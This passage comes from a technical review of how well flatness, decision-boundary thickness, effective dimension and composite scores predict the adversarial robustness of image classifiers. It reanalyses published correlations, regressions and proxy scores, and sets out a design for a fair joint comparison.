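| Average-case sharpness, adversarial loss | −0.36 | −0.15 | −0.12 | −0.42 |
| Worst-case sharpness, ordinary loss | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.12 | 0.18 |
| Adaptive sharpness, ordinary loss | 0.04 | −0.29 | −0.13 | 0.33 |
| PAC-Bayes 1/σ, unaltered images | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.25 | 0.15 |
| PAC-Bayes 1/σ, attacked images | 0.59 | 0.26 | −0.19 | 0.61 |
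| Training adversarial loss | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.12 | −0.58 |

Across all the networks, boundary thickness was unrelated to the gap. A limit of 1.5 on the training adversarial loss excludes networks that attacks defeat easily, and in about 75% of pairs of the remaining networks, the one with the thicker boundary had the smaller gap. Thickness also tracked the gap well among networks trained with plain adversarial training, the only kind Yang and colleagues compared when they proposed the measure. Kim and colleagues conclude that thickness is useful under these two conditions.

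Thickness seems to predict the gap mostly because it tracks how well a network has fitted its training images. The training adversarial loss is one of the two best predictors of the gap, which tends to be larger in networks that fit attacked training images better. This is partly arithmetic, because a lower training error widens the gap unless the test error falls equally far. Among networks with similar training losses (the similar-loss column), the tau for thickness is only 0.06.

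Networks with higher average-case sharpness, the measure from Stutz and colleagues, had smaller gaps but also lower robust accuracy. This can happen because networks that fail on nearly every attacked image have almost no gap. The smaller gaps alone therefore don't show that sharpness is desirable.

The relationship with robust accuracy was also fairly consistent when Kim and colleagues varied one setting at a time. The average tau for average-case sharpness was negative for all eight settings, from −0.30 for data augmentation to −0.82 for the number of attack steps. The average tau for thickness always had the expected positive sign, but it ranged from 0.06 for batch size to 0.62 for early stopping.

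Sharpness measures disagree even for the same networks and target. With robust accuracy as the target, tau ranges from −0.42 for average-case sharpness to 0.61 for the PAC-Bayes measure on attacked images. The 0.61 results from the way the PAC-Bayes measure works and is not evidence that sharp networks are far more robust. If an attack already defeats a network on nearly every image, noise in the weights can hardly raise the error by the required ten points, so the network counts as extremely flat. Kim and colleagues found that non-robust networks scored below 5 on this measure and robust ones above 5. The measure separates the two groups well, but it has little to do with flatness in the usual sense.

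The positive correlations for sharpness of the ordinary loss may have a similar cause. Adversarially trained networks are less confident, and lower confidence usually makes the ordinary loss sharper. These measures could therefore distinguish adversarially trained networks from others without predicting which adversarially trained network is the most robust.

Kim and colleagues also tested more than 100 published models from RobustBench, some of them transformer-based. The models covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Kim and colleagues highlight the cross-entropy loss, the margin between class probabilities, and the size of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels as reliable measures across all three data sets. They do not list boundary thickness or any measure of sharpness among them.

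### Simpson's paradox

Simpson's paradox occurs when a trend holds within each of several groups but disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose three networks trained by method A have boundary thicknesses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and gaps of 30, 28 and 26 points. Three others, trained by method B, have thicknesses of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and gaps of 50, 48 and 46 points. Within each method, thicker boundaries go with smaller gaps, so tau is −1. But every method B network has both a thicker boundary and a larger gap than every method A network. These nine cross-method pairs outnumber the six within-method pairs, so tau for all six networks together is 0.2.

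The results of Kim and colleagues show a similar pattern. When they split all their networks by whether they used early stopping, the average tau between thickness and the gap was −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.27. Only two groups go into that average, so tau must be positive in one and negative in the other.

Kim and colleagues first used a method from earlier research on ordinary generalization, which varies one setting, keeps the other seven fixed, and averages the resulting taus. The taus varied so much that they considered the averages uninformative. They therefore fixed one setting at a time instead, pooled all the networks that shared its value, computed tau within each pool, and averaged over the values. With this method, they found that thickness works better with plain adversarial training than with TRADES or MART.

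Some of the variation that troubled them is unavoidable. The number of attack steps has only two values, so each comparison involves a single pair of networks, and its tau can only be 1 or −1. The average tau for sharpness against the gap was −0.58, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.8, so a large spread here does not mean that the average is misleading.

Even with the training method fixed, architecture, augmentation and five other settings vary, so Simpson's paradox can still occur within each pool. Comparing networks that differ in only one setting is a stricter test, because nothing else about their training can explain a difference between them. It shows whether a measure responds correctly to a change in that setting, whereas pooling shows whether the measure can rank a mixed collection of networks.

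### Effective dimension and relative accuracy

Khachaturov and Mullins ran two sets of experiments on effective dimension. The first used ordinary networks of several sizes. They took 12 networks from the ResNet, ShuffleNetV2 and YOLOv8 families for ImageNet, and 19 networks from five families, including ResNet and VGG (an older convolutional design), for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They attacked each network with PGD and AutoAttack at bounds from 1/255 to 8/255, and tested it with random noise.

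Networks with a lower effective dimension generally kept more of their accuracy. The relationship was clearest for random noise. Under the attacks, ResNet on ImageNet and VGG on the CIFAR data did not follow this trend, and some VGG networks did better under PGD at higher effective dimensions.

Network size may partly explain this result, since larger networks in most families had a lower effective dimension and were also somewhat more robust. In the two exceptions, effective dimension did not fall as the networks grew, so these families could have helped to separate the effect of size from that of effective dimension. But the paper describes them inconsistently. One passage says that their robustness still followed their effective dimension, while another lists them as the main outliers from that relationship.

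In the second set of experiments, Khachaturov and Mullins trained a ResNet-18 and two WideResNets, combining ordinary training, plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART with adversarial weight perturbation and extra data. Weight perturbation lowered effective dimension by 24.0%, 23.2% and 19.1% on the three architectures. Adding extra data brought the reductions to 29–31%. Reductions this large suggest that weight perturbation flattened many moderately curved directions, not only the steepest few.

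In these networks, relative accuracy under attack fell roughly linearly as effective dimension rose, with an R-squared of at least 0.73 for each architecture. An effective dimension lower by 10 went with a relative accuracy about 5.5 percentage points higher. Each fit uses at most about a dozen networks and excludes outliers, which the paper describes as mainly poorly trained models. Ordinary training nearly always gave the highest effective dimension and offers little resistance to attack, so the difference between ordinary and adversarial training could account for much of the correlation. The paper does not give a separate figure for adversarially trained networks.

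The target also differs from the one in the other two comparisons. It is relative accuracy, which is accuracy under attack divided by accuracy on unaltered images. This ratio is reasonable for comparing networks of similar quality, but it can make a weak classifier look good because it measures only the share of accuracy that remains under attack. The top RobustBench model for CIFAR-10 has a relative accuracy of 0.79. The small network with a mathematical guarantee on the same list scores 0.73, although it misclassifies about two thirds of attacked images.

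For AutoAttack, Khachaturov and Mullins used top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the right class is among the network's five highest scores. This is lenient for CIFAR-10, where random guessing would achieve 50%. AutoAttack also stops as soon as the right class no longer has the highest score, and it isn't designed to push that class out of the top five. A network can therefore have high top-5 accuracy in this test even if the attack changes its answer on every image.

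They also compute the Hessian on test data, where a network that makes confident predictions will tend to have a low effective dimension. Part of the correlation could therefore come from ordinary performance on the test images. Computing the Hessian on training images, or on other held-out images, would avoid using the same images for both the measure and the target.

However, confidence alone cannot explain the results for adversarial training. Adversarially trained networks are less confident than ordinary ones, which should raise their effective dimension, but it was lower. Walter and colleagues, by contrast, found a slightly higher Hessian trace in an adversarially trained ResNet-18 than in an ordinary one. The findings are compatible if adversarial training leaves fewer curved directions but makes some of them more sharply curved. The discrepancy could also come from differences in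 the data, layers or networks used.

### How much of the conflict is real

The values that Stutz and colleagues list for their 19 networks are enough to calculate Kendall's tau between average-case sharpness and either target. This allows a direct comparison with the results of Kim and colleagues for the same measure:

| Target | Stutz and colleagues, 19 networks | Kim and colleagues, all networks | Kim and colleagues, training adversarial loss at most 1.5 |
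|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy on test images | −0.49 | −0.42 | not reported |
| Robust generalization gap | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.15 |

The two studies agree that the flatter of two networks had the higher robust accuracy roughly 70% to 75% of the time. Their published results seem to differ more because Stutz and colleagues emphasize the adversarial loss and use the Pearson correlation, which tends to give larger numbers than Kendall's tau. For two normally distributed quantities, a Pearson correlation of 0.85 corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.65.

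The choice of target also affects which kind of flatness looks better. For adversarial loss, the average-case measure did much better than the worst-case one (0.85 against 0.54). For robust error among the 19 listed networks, Kendall's tau is 0.49 for the average case and 0.52 for the worst case, so the average-case measure's advantage may not extend to robust accuracy.

The choice of networks explains part of the disagreement about the gap. All 19 networks in the first column had some form of adversarial training, and most were trained to the end. The ones that fitted their training images best had the largest gaps and tended to be the sharpest. The larger study includes ordinary networks, networks trained against one-step attacks, and networks with early stopping. Excluding networks with a high training adversarial loss shrinks tau from −0.36 to −0.15. Fixing the number of attack steps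 shrinks it to −0.10, more than fixing any other setting does.

The sign still does not turn positive, so something else must contribute, possibly the choice of images. Stutz and colleagues measured sharpness mainly on test images, while Kim and colleagues used training images. A network that has memorized its training images under attack is very confident about them, which can make the loss look flat there even if it is sharp on new images.

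The results for data augmentation fit this explanation. Among networks with a training adversarial loss of at most 1.5, varying only augmentation gave an average tau of −0.63 between sharpness and the gap. Augmentation makes memorization harder, so it would narrow the gap and make the loss on training images look sharper. However, Stutz and colleagues report that sharpness on training images predicted test robustness well in their own networks. Computing both versions of sharpness on the larger set of networks would settle the question, but nobody seems to have done this.

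The choice of networks causes similar reversals elsewhere in robustness research. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) repeated several published comparisons of image classifiers, first with models like the original ones and then with a much broader collection. In the narrow set, adversarial robustness correlated with robustness to corrupted images (0.65) and to other changes in the data (0.69), but neither correlation was significant in the broad set. Adversarial training also appeared to improve the match between networks' confidence and their accuracy in the narrow set, but to worsen it in the broad one.

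The evidence is therefore strongest that average-case flatness of the adversarial loss correlates with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Two studies with different networks support this claim, but it does not extend to other measures of flatness. It is also of limited practical use, because a measure that ranks more than a quarter of model pairs in the wrong order cannot reliably choose between two good models.

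### Audits of generalization measures

Researchers who study ordinary generalization, meaning performance on new, unaltered images, have faced the same problems for longer. Two audits of their measures included several kinds also used in the robustness comparisons, but neither audit tested adversarial robustness.

In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue that a theory of generalization should hold in every setting it claims to cover, so its worst result matters more than its average. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and varied the width, depth, learning rate, amount of training data and data set. Each test compared two training setups that differed in one of these. They trained each setup from ten random starts, which gave 100 pairs of networks per test, and counted how often a measure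 correctly predicted which network in a pair had the larger generalization error.

The audit covered 24 measures and about 1.6 million comparisons. Every measure, including some that did well on average, predicted the wrong effect in every pair for at least one change in settings. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but the effects of depth and width were much harder to predict. Measures based on PAC-Bayes, including a magnitude-aware version of flatness, did best on depth.

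Dziugaite and colleagues also discarded comparisons in which the difference in generalization error was too small to distinguish from random variation. This left only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons that varied width. Rankings of networks with nearly equal robustness could be just as noisy, and Kim and colleagues' overall taus count every pair equally, however small the difference.

The same paper uses the support vector machine to explain why a measure can predict well without causing what it predicts. A support vector machine places a linear boundary as far as possible from the training examples. The size of its trained weights is related to its error on new data, but only because of how the training procedure chose them. Rescaling the weights afterwards changes no prediction, as in the last-layer experiment of Walter and colleagues.

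Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many measures of generalization are fragile because small changes to training can shift them enormously while barely affecting test error. Their main example is the path norm, a measure of weight size that is unaffected by layer rescaling. For a ResNet-50 trained on FashionMNIST with SGD, the path norm started at about 100,000 for small training sets and fell as the set grew. Test error stayed similar when they switched to Adam at the same learning rate, which lowered the path norm to around 0.1, and when they cut Adam's learning rate to a tenth, which raised it to between 100,000 and a million.

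Some measures also keep changing after the network has fitted all its training images. With Adam at the higher learning rate, the path norm grew about a hundredfold over training and was still rising after training accuracy reached 100%. With SGD, it declined slowly. In networks with normalization layers, Zhang and Louis prove that two different training schedules can produce identical predictions at every step while the weights in one of them grow without limit. Any measure that depends on the raw size of the weights will then rise even though the classifier is the same.

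A measure can also have the opposite problem and be too insensitive. One well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure was fairly stable under changes to training, but it gave nearly the same values for handwritten digits, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, even though their error rates clearly differed. Stability alone therefore doesn't make a measure useful. Measures based on the number of weights were among the most stable in the audit, but across the 1,344 robustness networks, the number of weights had almost no correlation with the gap (tau = −0.03).

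Zhang and Louis recommend that anyone proposing a measure report how it changes with the optimizer and learning rate, with harder data, and with further training after the network fits its training data perfectly. They partly accept the objection that the optimizer can change what a network learns and that a good measure should reflect this, but they criticize measures that change when the network's predictions do not.

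An equivalent test for robustness would collect networks with nearly equal robust accuracy under AutoAttack and check how much each measure varies among them. The 19 networks of Stutz and colleagues allow a small version of this test. Networks trained with weight averaging, label smoothing or the SiLU activation function all had robust accuracy between 38.8% and 40.0%, but their average-case sharpness ranged from 0.65 to 1.71. This spread is larger than the difference in mean sharpness between the most and least robust groups.

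### The missing joint comparison

No published study appears to have measured flatness, boundary geometry and effective dimension on the same set of networks. Salvatore and colleagues come closest with their comparison of 18 networks, but their measure of dimension concerns the inputs rather than the weights. Paiton and colleagues measured only boundary geometry.

There is little evidence on transformers. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) tracked sharpness in a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer during adversarial training. Sharpness first rose, then oscillated and gradually declined, while the adversarial loss fell throughout. These changes within training runs do not show whether the flatter of two finished transformers is more robust. Chen and colleagues compared 181 finished vision transformers, but they related sharpness to local sensitivity and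 did not test the models against attacks.

In *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*, Glowacki (2026) compared two small transformers that classify particle collisions. One had an extra training penalty that encouraged it to respect a symmetry of physics. The penalized network's largest Hessian eigenvalue was 8% of the other's, and its Hessian trace was 12% of the other's. The two were almost equally accurate on ordinary data, but the penalized network lost less performance when random noise distorted the particles' measured momentum. Glowacki treats the trace as an approximation to effective dimension, although the two can rank networks in opposite orders. Because the study compared only two networks and tested no adversarial attacks, it cannot establish a link between either quantity and adversarial robustness.

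No study appears to have compared all three measures across a set of language models. The available evidence consists of small experiments on single measures, such as experiments on sharpness along attacks in three models and on sharpness-aware minimization in a film-review classifier.

A joint comparison for image classifiers could start from the code and trained networks that Kim and colleagues released. Khachaturov and Mullins used the same software for their experiments on adversarial training. Computing effective dimension for the released networks would let researchers compare it with the existing values for boundary thickness and sharpness, using the same attack and targets for all three.

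## Attempts to combine the measures into one score

Khachaturov and Mullins proposed combining effective dimension, boundary geometry and flatness, but gave no formula and tested no combination. Kim and colleagues ran the fullest test of the general idea, using regressions to predict the robust generalization gap from several measures at once. Other researchers have combined different measures into scores, mostly to avoid the computation that running attacks requires.

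### Predicting the gap from several measures

Kim and colleagues restricted the regressions to networks with a training adversarial loss of at most 1.5. They used that loss as the first predictor, because it had the most consistent correlation with the gap, and then added each other measure in turn. One of the two best partners was the size of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels, averaged over unaltered training images. The fitted formula, in percentage points, is

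$$\text{gap} = 57.32 - 23.87\,L - 514.11\,G$$

where L is the training adversarial loss and G is the gradient size. A network with L = 1.0 and G = 0.02 has a predicted gap of 57.32 − 23.87 − 10.28, or about 23 points. With G = 0.1 the prediction is −18 points, which would mean that the network resists attacks far better on new images than on its training images. The formula is therefore unreliable outside the range of networks behind it.

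Kendall's tau between the predicted and actual gaps was 0.81. The paper's reported improvement of 0.18 is over the gradient alone. With the loss alone, tau is already 0.76, so adding the gradient raises the share of correctly ordered pairs only from 88% to about 90%.

The figure of 0.81 also seems to come from the same networks that determined the coefficients. In a five-fold test, which fits the formula on four fifths of the networks and predicts the rest, the same two measures averaged 0.77. This test used forward selection, which adds whichever measure helps most at each step:

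| Measures in the formula | Latest addition | Average tau | Standard deviation across folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training adversarial loss | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| 2 | Input gradient, unaltered images | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| 3 | PAC-Bayes flatness, attacked images | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| 4 | Input gradient, attacked images | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| All | | 0.82 | 0.09 |

Almost all the benefit comes from the first three measures. One of them is a flatness measure, so flatness adds some benefit beyond that of the loss and the gradient. Judging by its label, this flatness measure seems to be the magnitude-aware version of PAC-Bayes flatness, although the paper defines only the plain version.

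Forward selection did not pick boundary thickness. Among these networks, thickness on its own correlates fairly strongly with the gap, but the loss already contains most of that information. A formula with the loss and thickness had an R-squared of 0.86, tied for the lowest of all the pairs, compared with 0.91 for the loss and the input gradient. Effective dimension was not among the candidates, so the regressions covered only two of the three families.

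### How the folds may have affected the result

Kim and colleagues do not report how they divided the networks into folds. The 1,344 networks form a grid of training settings, so each adversarially trained network differs from 12 others in only one setting, such as the batch size. If the folds were random, about ten of those 12 would be among the networks used for fitting, and the test would provide little evidence of how well the fit carries over to unfamiliar networks.

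The results suggest that the folds were not random. With a single predictor, fitting a line cannot change how the loss ranks the networks, so each fold's tau depends only on which networks it contains. Random folds of 100 networks should have an average tau of about 0.76 and typically differ from one another by about 0.03, but the reported average was 0.72, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Each fold probably contained a block of similar networks, which makes the test somewhat harder.

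Even so, related models that differ in some other setting would fall on both sides of the split. The selection procedure also appears to have used the same folds to choose the measures and to score them, which slightly favours the measures it chose. No result shows how well the formula works for an architecture or training method that was not used to fit it.

### Why the gap is easier to predict than robust accuracy

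Robust accuracy on test images was much harder to predict than the gap. The best pair that Kim and colleagues tried, the training adversarial loss with PAC-Bayes flatness on attacked images, had an R-squared of 0.48. Pairing the loss with adaptive sharpness gave 0.41, with boundary thickness 0.20, and with average-case sharpness of the adversarial loss 0.12. The loss and input gradient together explained 91% of the variation in the gap but only 9% of the variation in robust accuracy.

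The training adversarial loss mostly reflects robust accuracy on training images. That accuracy helps determine the gap between training and test robust accuracy, but two networks can differ widely in it and still be equally robust on test images.

The formula doesn't save computation either. Computing its main component requires running PGD on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Running the same attack on the 10,000 test images takes a fifth of the computation and measures robust accuracy directly. The formula is a poor substitute for a robustness test, but it may still help researchers study overfitting.

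### Scores based on how well classes separate

Some newer scores need no adversarial examples. Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, propose a Robustness Difference Index, which measures how well a network separates its classes internally. It takes the network's feature vectors for a set of unaltered images and groups them by predicted class. The within-class distance is the average distance from each vector to the centre of its class. The between-class distance is the average distance from the class centres to their common centre. The score is

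$$\text{RDI}=\frac{\text{between}-\text{within}}{\max(\text{between},\,\text{within})}$$

If the between-class distance is 5 and the within-class distance is 2, the score is 0.6. Multiplying all the features by a constant does not change the score.

Song and colleagues designed the index partly to fix ROBY, an older score that adds up within-class distances and subtracts between-class ones. ROBY measures the two kinds of distance differently, which gives them unequal influence. It also rescales each distance from 0 to 1 within each network, so values from different networks are not comparable.

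The tests covered six architectures on each of four image data sets, seven on a fifth, and five speech-recognition models. On every data set, networks with a higher index had higher average accuracy under attack. Almost all adversarially trained networks also scored higher than their ordinarily trained counterparts. Computing the index took 4.4 seconds on average, compared with 133 seconds for a PGD attack.

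This validation is limited, however. With six networks per data set, the ranking could largely reflect which architectures are better classifiers. The CIFAR-10 attack was also weaker than its stated bound. It allowed each pixel value to change by 0.1, but PGD took only ten steps of 0.0025, so it could change a pixel value by at most 0.025. The index measures distances between features, not how far an attacker must change the pixels to move those features.

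Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, tested a slightly different version of the index on ten published robust CIFAR-10 models. The paper reports a tau of 0.82 with AutoAttack accuracy, while the values it lists for the ten models give 0.87. Both figures are high, but the models' robust accuracies range widely, from 43% to 71%, and the index put the two most robust models in the wrong order.

The same software calculates a security score using Talluri's hand-chosen weights: 0.4 for accuracy on unaltered images, 0.4 for the average share of attacks that fail, and 0.2 for the share of images with a proven guarantee. An ordinary network with 95% accuracy that fails under every attack scores 0.38. A network with 50% accuracy and no guarantees scores lower, at 0.36, even though it withstands 40% of attacks. Because the score is calculated from attack results, it can summarize a robustness test but not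 replace one.

### Scores based on confidence

In *GREAT Score*, Li, Chen and Ho (2023) use the output margin, measured in probabilities. They feed the classifier images from a generative model, subtract the probability of the strongest wrong class from that of the correct class, and set negative results to zero. The score is the average of these margins, multiplied by about 1.25. It needs only one pass through the network per image, which made it 800 to 2,000 times faster than AutoAttack.

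The score had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 with robust accuracy on RobustBench across 17 published CIFAR-10 models. Spearman correlation compares rankings, as Kendall's tau does, but usually gives larger values. The model with the highest score ranked seventh in robust accuracy.

Li and colleagues then calibrated the score with a temperature, a number that divides a model's raw outputs before they become probabilities. They chose the temperature at which the score's ranking of the 17 models best matched the ranking by length of successful attacks, and the correlation with RobustBench rose to 0.90. The improvement shows that the score depends strongly on the scale of a model's raw outputs. However, the calibrated score now requires running attacks, and its correlation was measured on the same models used to choose the temperature. For five ImageNet models, the paper reports the correlation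 as both 0.8 and 0.9, but the values it lists yield 0.8.

Li and colleagues present the score as a certified lower bound on the average distance to an adversarial example, but this cannot be true of every classifier. A network that gives the correct class a probability lead of 0.9 on each image scores 1.13. Ordinary networks are usually very confident, yet the ordinary ResNet-50 that Paiton and colleagues measured had a boundary within 0.25 of 98 out of 100 images. Multiplying a classifier's class scores by a large constant also pushes the supposed guarantee towards 1.25 without moving the boundary. The experiments did not expose this problem because they included only models with some robustness to attacks.

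### Combining ingredients by proof

A composite doesn't need arbitrary weights if a proof determines how its parts fit together. The standard example divides the output margin by a limit on how fast the model's outputs can change. As *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) explains, no attack of L2 size below

$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt2\;C}$$

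can change the answer, where C is the network's Lipschitz constant. Multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies the margin and C by ten, so the radius stays the same.

Curvature can refine the estimate, as in the bound of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, but here with class scores in place of the loss. Let m be the score difference at an image, g the length of its gradient with respect to the pixels, and K a limit on how quickly that gradient can change. An attack of length r can reduce the score difference by at most gr + ½Kr², so the label is safe up to

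$$r=\frac{2m}{g+\sqrt{g^2+2Km}}$$

The formula fixes how much the margin m, the slope g and the curvature K each count. Multiplying all three by the same constant does not change the score. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* also derives certificates from first derivatives and a curvature constant.

The main difficulty is finding C or K. Rigorous bounds on them are often so loose that the guaranteed radius is tiny. The CLEVER score instead estimates the slope from samples around the image, and an extension adds curvature for networks with smooth functions. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) adapts this approach to attacks that remove people from a vision system's output. Its score, Quad-CLEVER, predicts how much computation an attack will need, and the paper does not present it as a guaranteed radius.

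Neither flatness in the weights nor effective dimension appears in these formulas. Ma and Ying's first-layer proofs use flatness to bound the slope g at training images, but standard software can compute g directly with a single gradient calculation, so flatness would add only an indirect estimate of g to a score of this type. Flatness could contribute more if it indicated how the slope behaves around new images, but existing proofs do not establish this for ordinary image classifiers.

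### Evidence from architecture search

Researchers who automate the design of neural networks have more experience with combining proxies. They use "zero-cost proxies", which score a design in seconds, usually before any training. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, describes an emerging view of these proxies as weak learners, meaning predictors that are unreliable alone but useful together.

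Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023), in *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, used existing proxies to predict the performance of network designs in NAS-Bench-201, a standard benchmark. A single proxy was enough to predict accuracy on unaltered images, but predicting robust accuracy required several together.

How one combines the measures matters, though. *ZAPS* (2026) compared ways of merging the rankings from up to 13 proxies on the same benchmark, with accuracy on unaltered images as the target. Every merged ranking was far worse than the best single proxy at finding top designs. The proxy with the highest overall rank correlation, 0.775, had none of the 100 best designs among its first 200 choices, so a score can order most models well and still fail to identify the best ones.

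These two results are compatible because Lukasik and colleagues fitted a predictor to known outcomes, which lets it learn a weight for each proxy, whereas simple merging gives bad proxies the same influence as good ones. But these proxies describe network designs before training, while flatness, boundary geometry and effective dimension describe trained networks, so the evidence applies to them only by analogy.

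### Overlap and changing signs

Combining measures helps less when they are strongly correlated with one another. Suppose three measures each have a correlation of 0.5 with robust accuracy, so each alone accounts for 25% of the variation in it. If the measures are uncorrelated, their best linear combination accounts for 75%. This falls to 37.5% if each pair has a correlation of 0.5, and to 27% at 0.9. Flatness and effective dimension are computed from the same Hessian eigenvalues, so the correlation between them could be large, although nobody seems to have measured it across a broad set of robust networks.

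Overlap also makes the weights hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues fitted a second formula that pairs the training adversarial loss L with M, the average probability margin on attacked training images:

$$\text{gap} = 81.17\,M + 13.52\,L - 20.60$$

The loss has a positive weight here but a negative one in the first formula. Loss and margin on the same attacked images measure nearly the same thing, so a change in one regression weight can offset a change in the other, and so neither formula shows whether raising the loss would widen or narrow the gap.

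Even a single measure's correlation with the gap can change sign when the set of networks changes. The inverse margin, which is large when many training images have small margins, had a tau with the gap of 0.07 across all 1,344 networks but −0.48 among those with a low training adversarial loss. The average-case sharpness of the adversarial loss had opposite relationships with the gap in the networks of Stutz and colleagues and in those of Kim and colleagues. A fixed weight that suits one collection could therefore make predictions worse in another.

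### Units, architecture and confidence

Fitted weights also depend on units. If the coefficient of −514.11 for the input gradient was fitted with pixel values from 0 to 1, the equivalent coefficient for values from 0 to 255 would be about −131,000. Effective dimension changes with the constant z and with the scale of the loss. One can standardize each measure by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, but a network's score then depends on which other networks are in the comparison.

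Architecture causes a similar problem. Kim and colleagues computed one measure from the sizes of the weights in all layers. It ranged from roughly 50 to 100 for ResNet-18 but from 140 to 200 for a WideResNet. Its tau with the gap was 0.18 overall and 0.37 when they compared networks of the same architecture. If a composite gave this measure half a point per unit, moving from the middle of the ResNet-18 range to the middle of the WideResNet range would change the score by almost 50 points, regardless of how robust the networks were.

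Differences in confidence are harder to correct with a weighted sum. Greater confidence lowers the Hessian trace but thins the boundary, so its effects on a composite could partly cancel. But the trace eventually falls exponentially as the logits grow, while thickness falls only in inverse proportion to them, so no fixed pair of weights can cancel the effects at every level of confidence. The ratio of margin to slope cancels the effect of confidence exactly, which is a good reason to choose measures for their mathematical properties before fitting weights.

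### What happens when someone optimizes the score

A score that works for existing networks may fail once people train networks to improve it. Suppose the correct class's logit exceeds that of its only rival by 4 on every attacked training image, so the adversarial loss is 0.018. Dividing all the logits by four raises the loss to 0.313, which lowers the gap predicted by the formula by 7 points. The input gradient also grows, which lowers the predicted gap further. Yet the network still classifies every image as before, and the same adversarial examples succeed or fail.

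The gradient term would also mislead anyone who used the score to design a network. Its weight is negative, so increasing the gradient reduces the predicted gap. But *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) treats penalizing large input gradients as a method of robust training, alongside adversarial training. Both methods reduced curvature, adjusted for gradient size, by a factor of more than 1,000 compared with an ordinary network. The weight is probably negative because networks have tiny gradients at training images they have memorized.

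An optimizer can also game a score by using symmetries in the weights, which leave every prediction unchanged but can alter measures such as the uncentered relative sharpness that Opazo examined. A composite score that includes such a measure has the same flaw, because the optimizer can improve the composite by changing only the measure that is easiest to manipulate.

### The case for a composite and the case for a profile

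The best argument for a composite is that different measures fail on different networks. Flatness can be misleading when confidence varies, and a Hessian does not detect the grey-border weakness described earlier. Measuring boundary distance directly would catch both problems, but it depends on finding the nearest boundary point. A combined predictor could learn when to rely on each measure. Forward selection gives modest support for this, since adding PAC-Bayes flatness at the third step improved both the average tau and its consistency across folds.

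A composite score could also benefit from a measure that does not correlate with robustness by itself. For example, if the trace reflects both robustness and confidence, subtracting the effect of confidence could make the trace a better predictor of robustness, even if average confidence does not predict robustness alone. Testing each measure separately and discarding the weak ones would miss this benefit.

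A profile, meaning a short list of separate numbers, keeps information that a composite discards. For example, a composite could give the same score to two networks that both withstand an attack on 50% of test images, even if the first withstands it on 95% of its training images and the second on 55%. The first has overfitted, so early stopping or adversarial weight perturbation may help. The second has barely overfitted and may need more capacity or longer training.

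Even robust accuracy is better reported as a curve than as a single number. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends plotting the share of correctly classified inputs against the size of the permitted attack. One network may do better against small attacks and another against large ones, in which case neither is more robust overall. Rankings can also change slightly with the size of the bound. Li and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.95 between AutoAttack rankings at L2 bounds of 0.3 and 0.7.

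On current evidence, a profile of separate measures is better than a composite score for understanding or improving a network. But selecting one model from a hundred requires ranking them, and a composite score would be worthwhile if it did that more accurately or with less computation than a direct attack.

### A fair trial

A fair trial would measure flatness, boundary geometry and effective dimension on the same networks. The networks Kim and colleagues released include only a ResNet-18 and two similar WideResNets, so the trial should add vision transformers and other convolutional designs. It should include at least one version of each family of measures that withstands rescaling. Researchers would also need to fix the scale of the loss, the images used for the Hessian and the value of z in advance. Detailed boundary measurements may be too slow for so many networks, and Paiton and colleagues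 leave a large comparison across architectures to future work. Measuring the distance to the nearest boundary point on a few hundred images would be more feasible.

Researchers should test a composite score on whole groups of networks that were not used to fit it. For example, they could fit it to convolutional networks and test it on transformers, or fit it to networks trained with plain adversarial training and TRADES and test it on networks trained with MART. They should choose the component measures and their weights without looking at the held-out group. They should also report results for adversarially trained networks separately, because these networks are easy to distinguish from ordinary ones, which could inflate the correlation between the score and robustness when the two are pooled.

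The combined score should mainly predict AutoAttack accuracy on test images. Kim and colleagues estimated that attacking all 60,000 images for every network would take a year. Using 1,000 test images per network would cut that to about a week. The sampling error for a network with 50% robust accuracy would be about 1.6 percentage points, which is small enough for a broad comparison. Comparing the best networks would require more images.

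Noise in the target also limits how well any proxy can do. Li and colleagues repeatedly drew 10,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet test images and ranked models by AutoAttack accuracy on each sample. On average, these rankings had a rank correlation of only 0.91 with the ranking on all the images. A trial should estimate this limit before judging a proxy that falls short of a perfect correlation.

The composite should be compared mainly with a short PGD attack that uses the same amount of computation. In the version that Kim and colleagues used, average-case sharpness requires a PGD run for the original weights and for each of ten random weight changes, so the same computation could instead run PGD once on eleven times as many images. The Robustness Difference Index is harder for PGD to match because it takes only a thirtieth of the time. In the time the index needs to process all 10,000 CIFAR-10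 test images, PGD could attack about 333 of them, which would give a rough estimate of robustness with a sampling error of about 2.7 percentage points. The index would be useful if it ranked networks better than that estimate.

Some evidence suggests that the short attack will do well. *Beyond Accuracy* compared a combination of PGD and a one-step attack with AutoAttack, and the results led to similar conclusions about most training and design choices. Two choices appeared to improve robustness only under the PGD and one-step combination, but those differences were not statistically significant. The trial should include some networks with vanishing gradients, because PGD can fail badly on them and a composite score that identified them would have an advantage.

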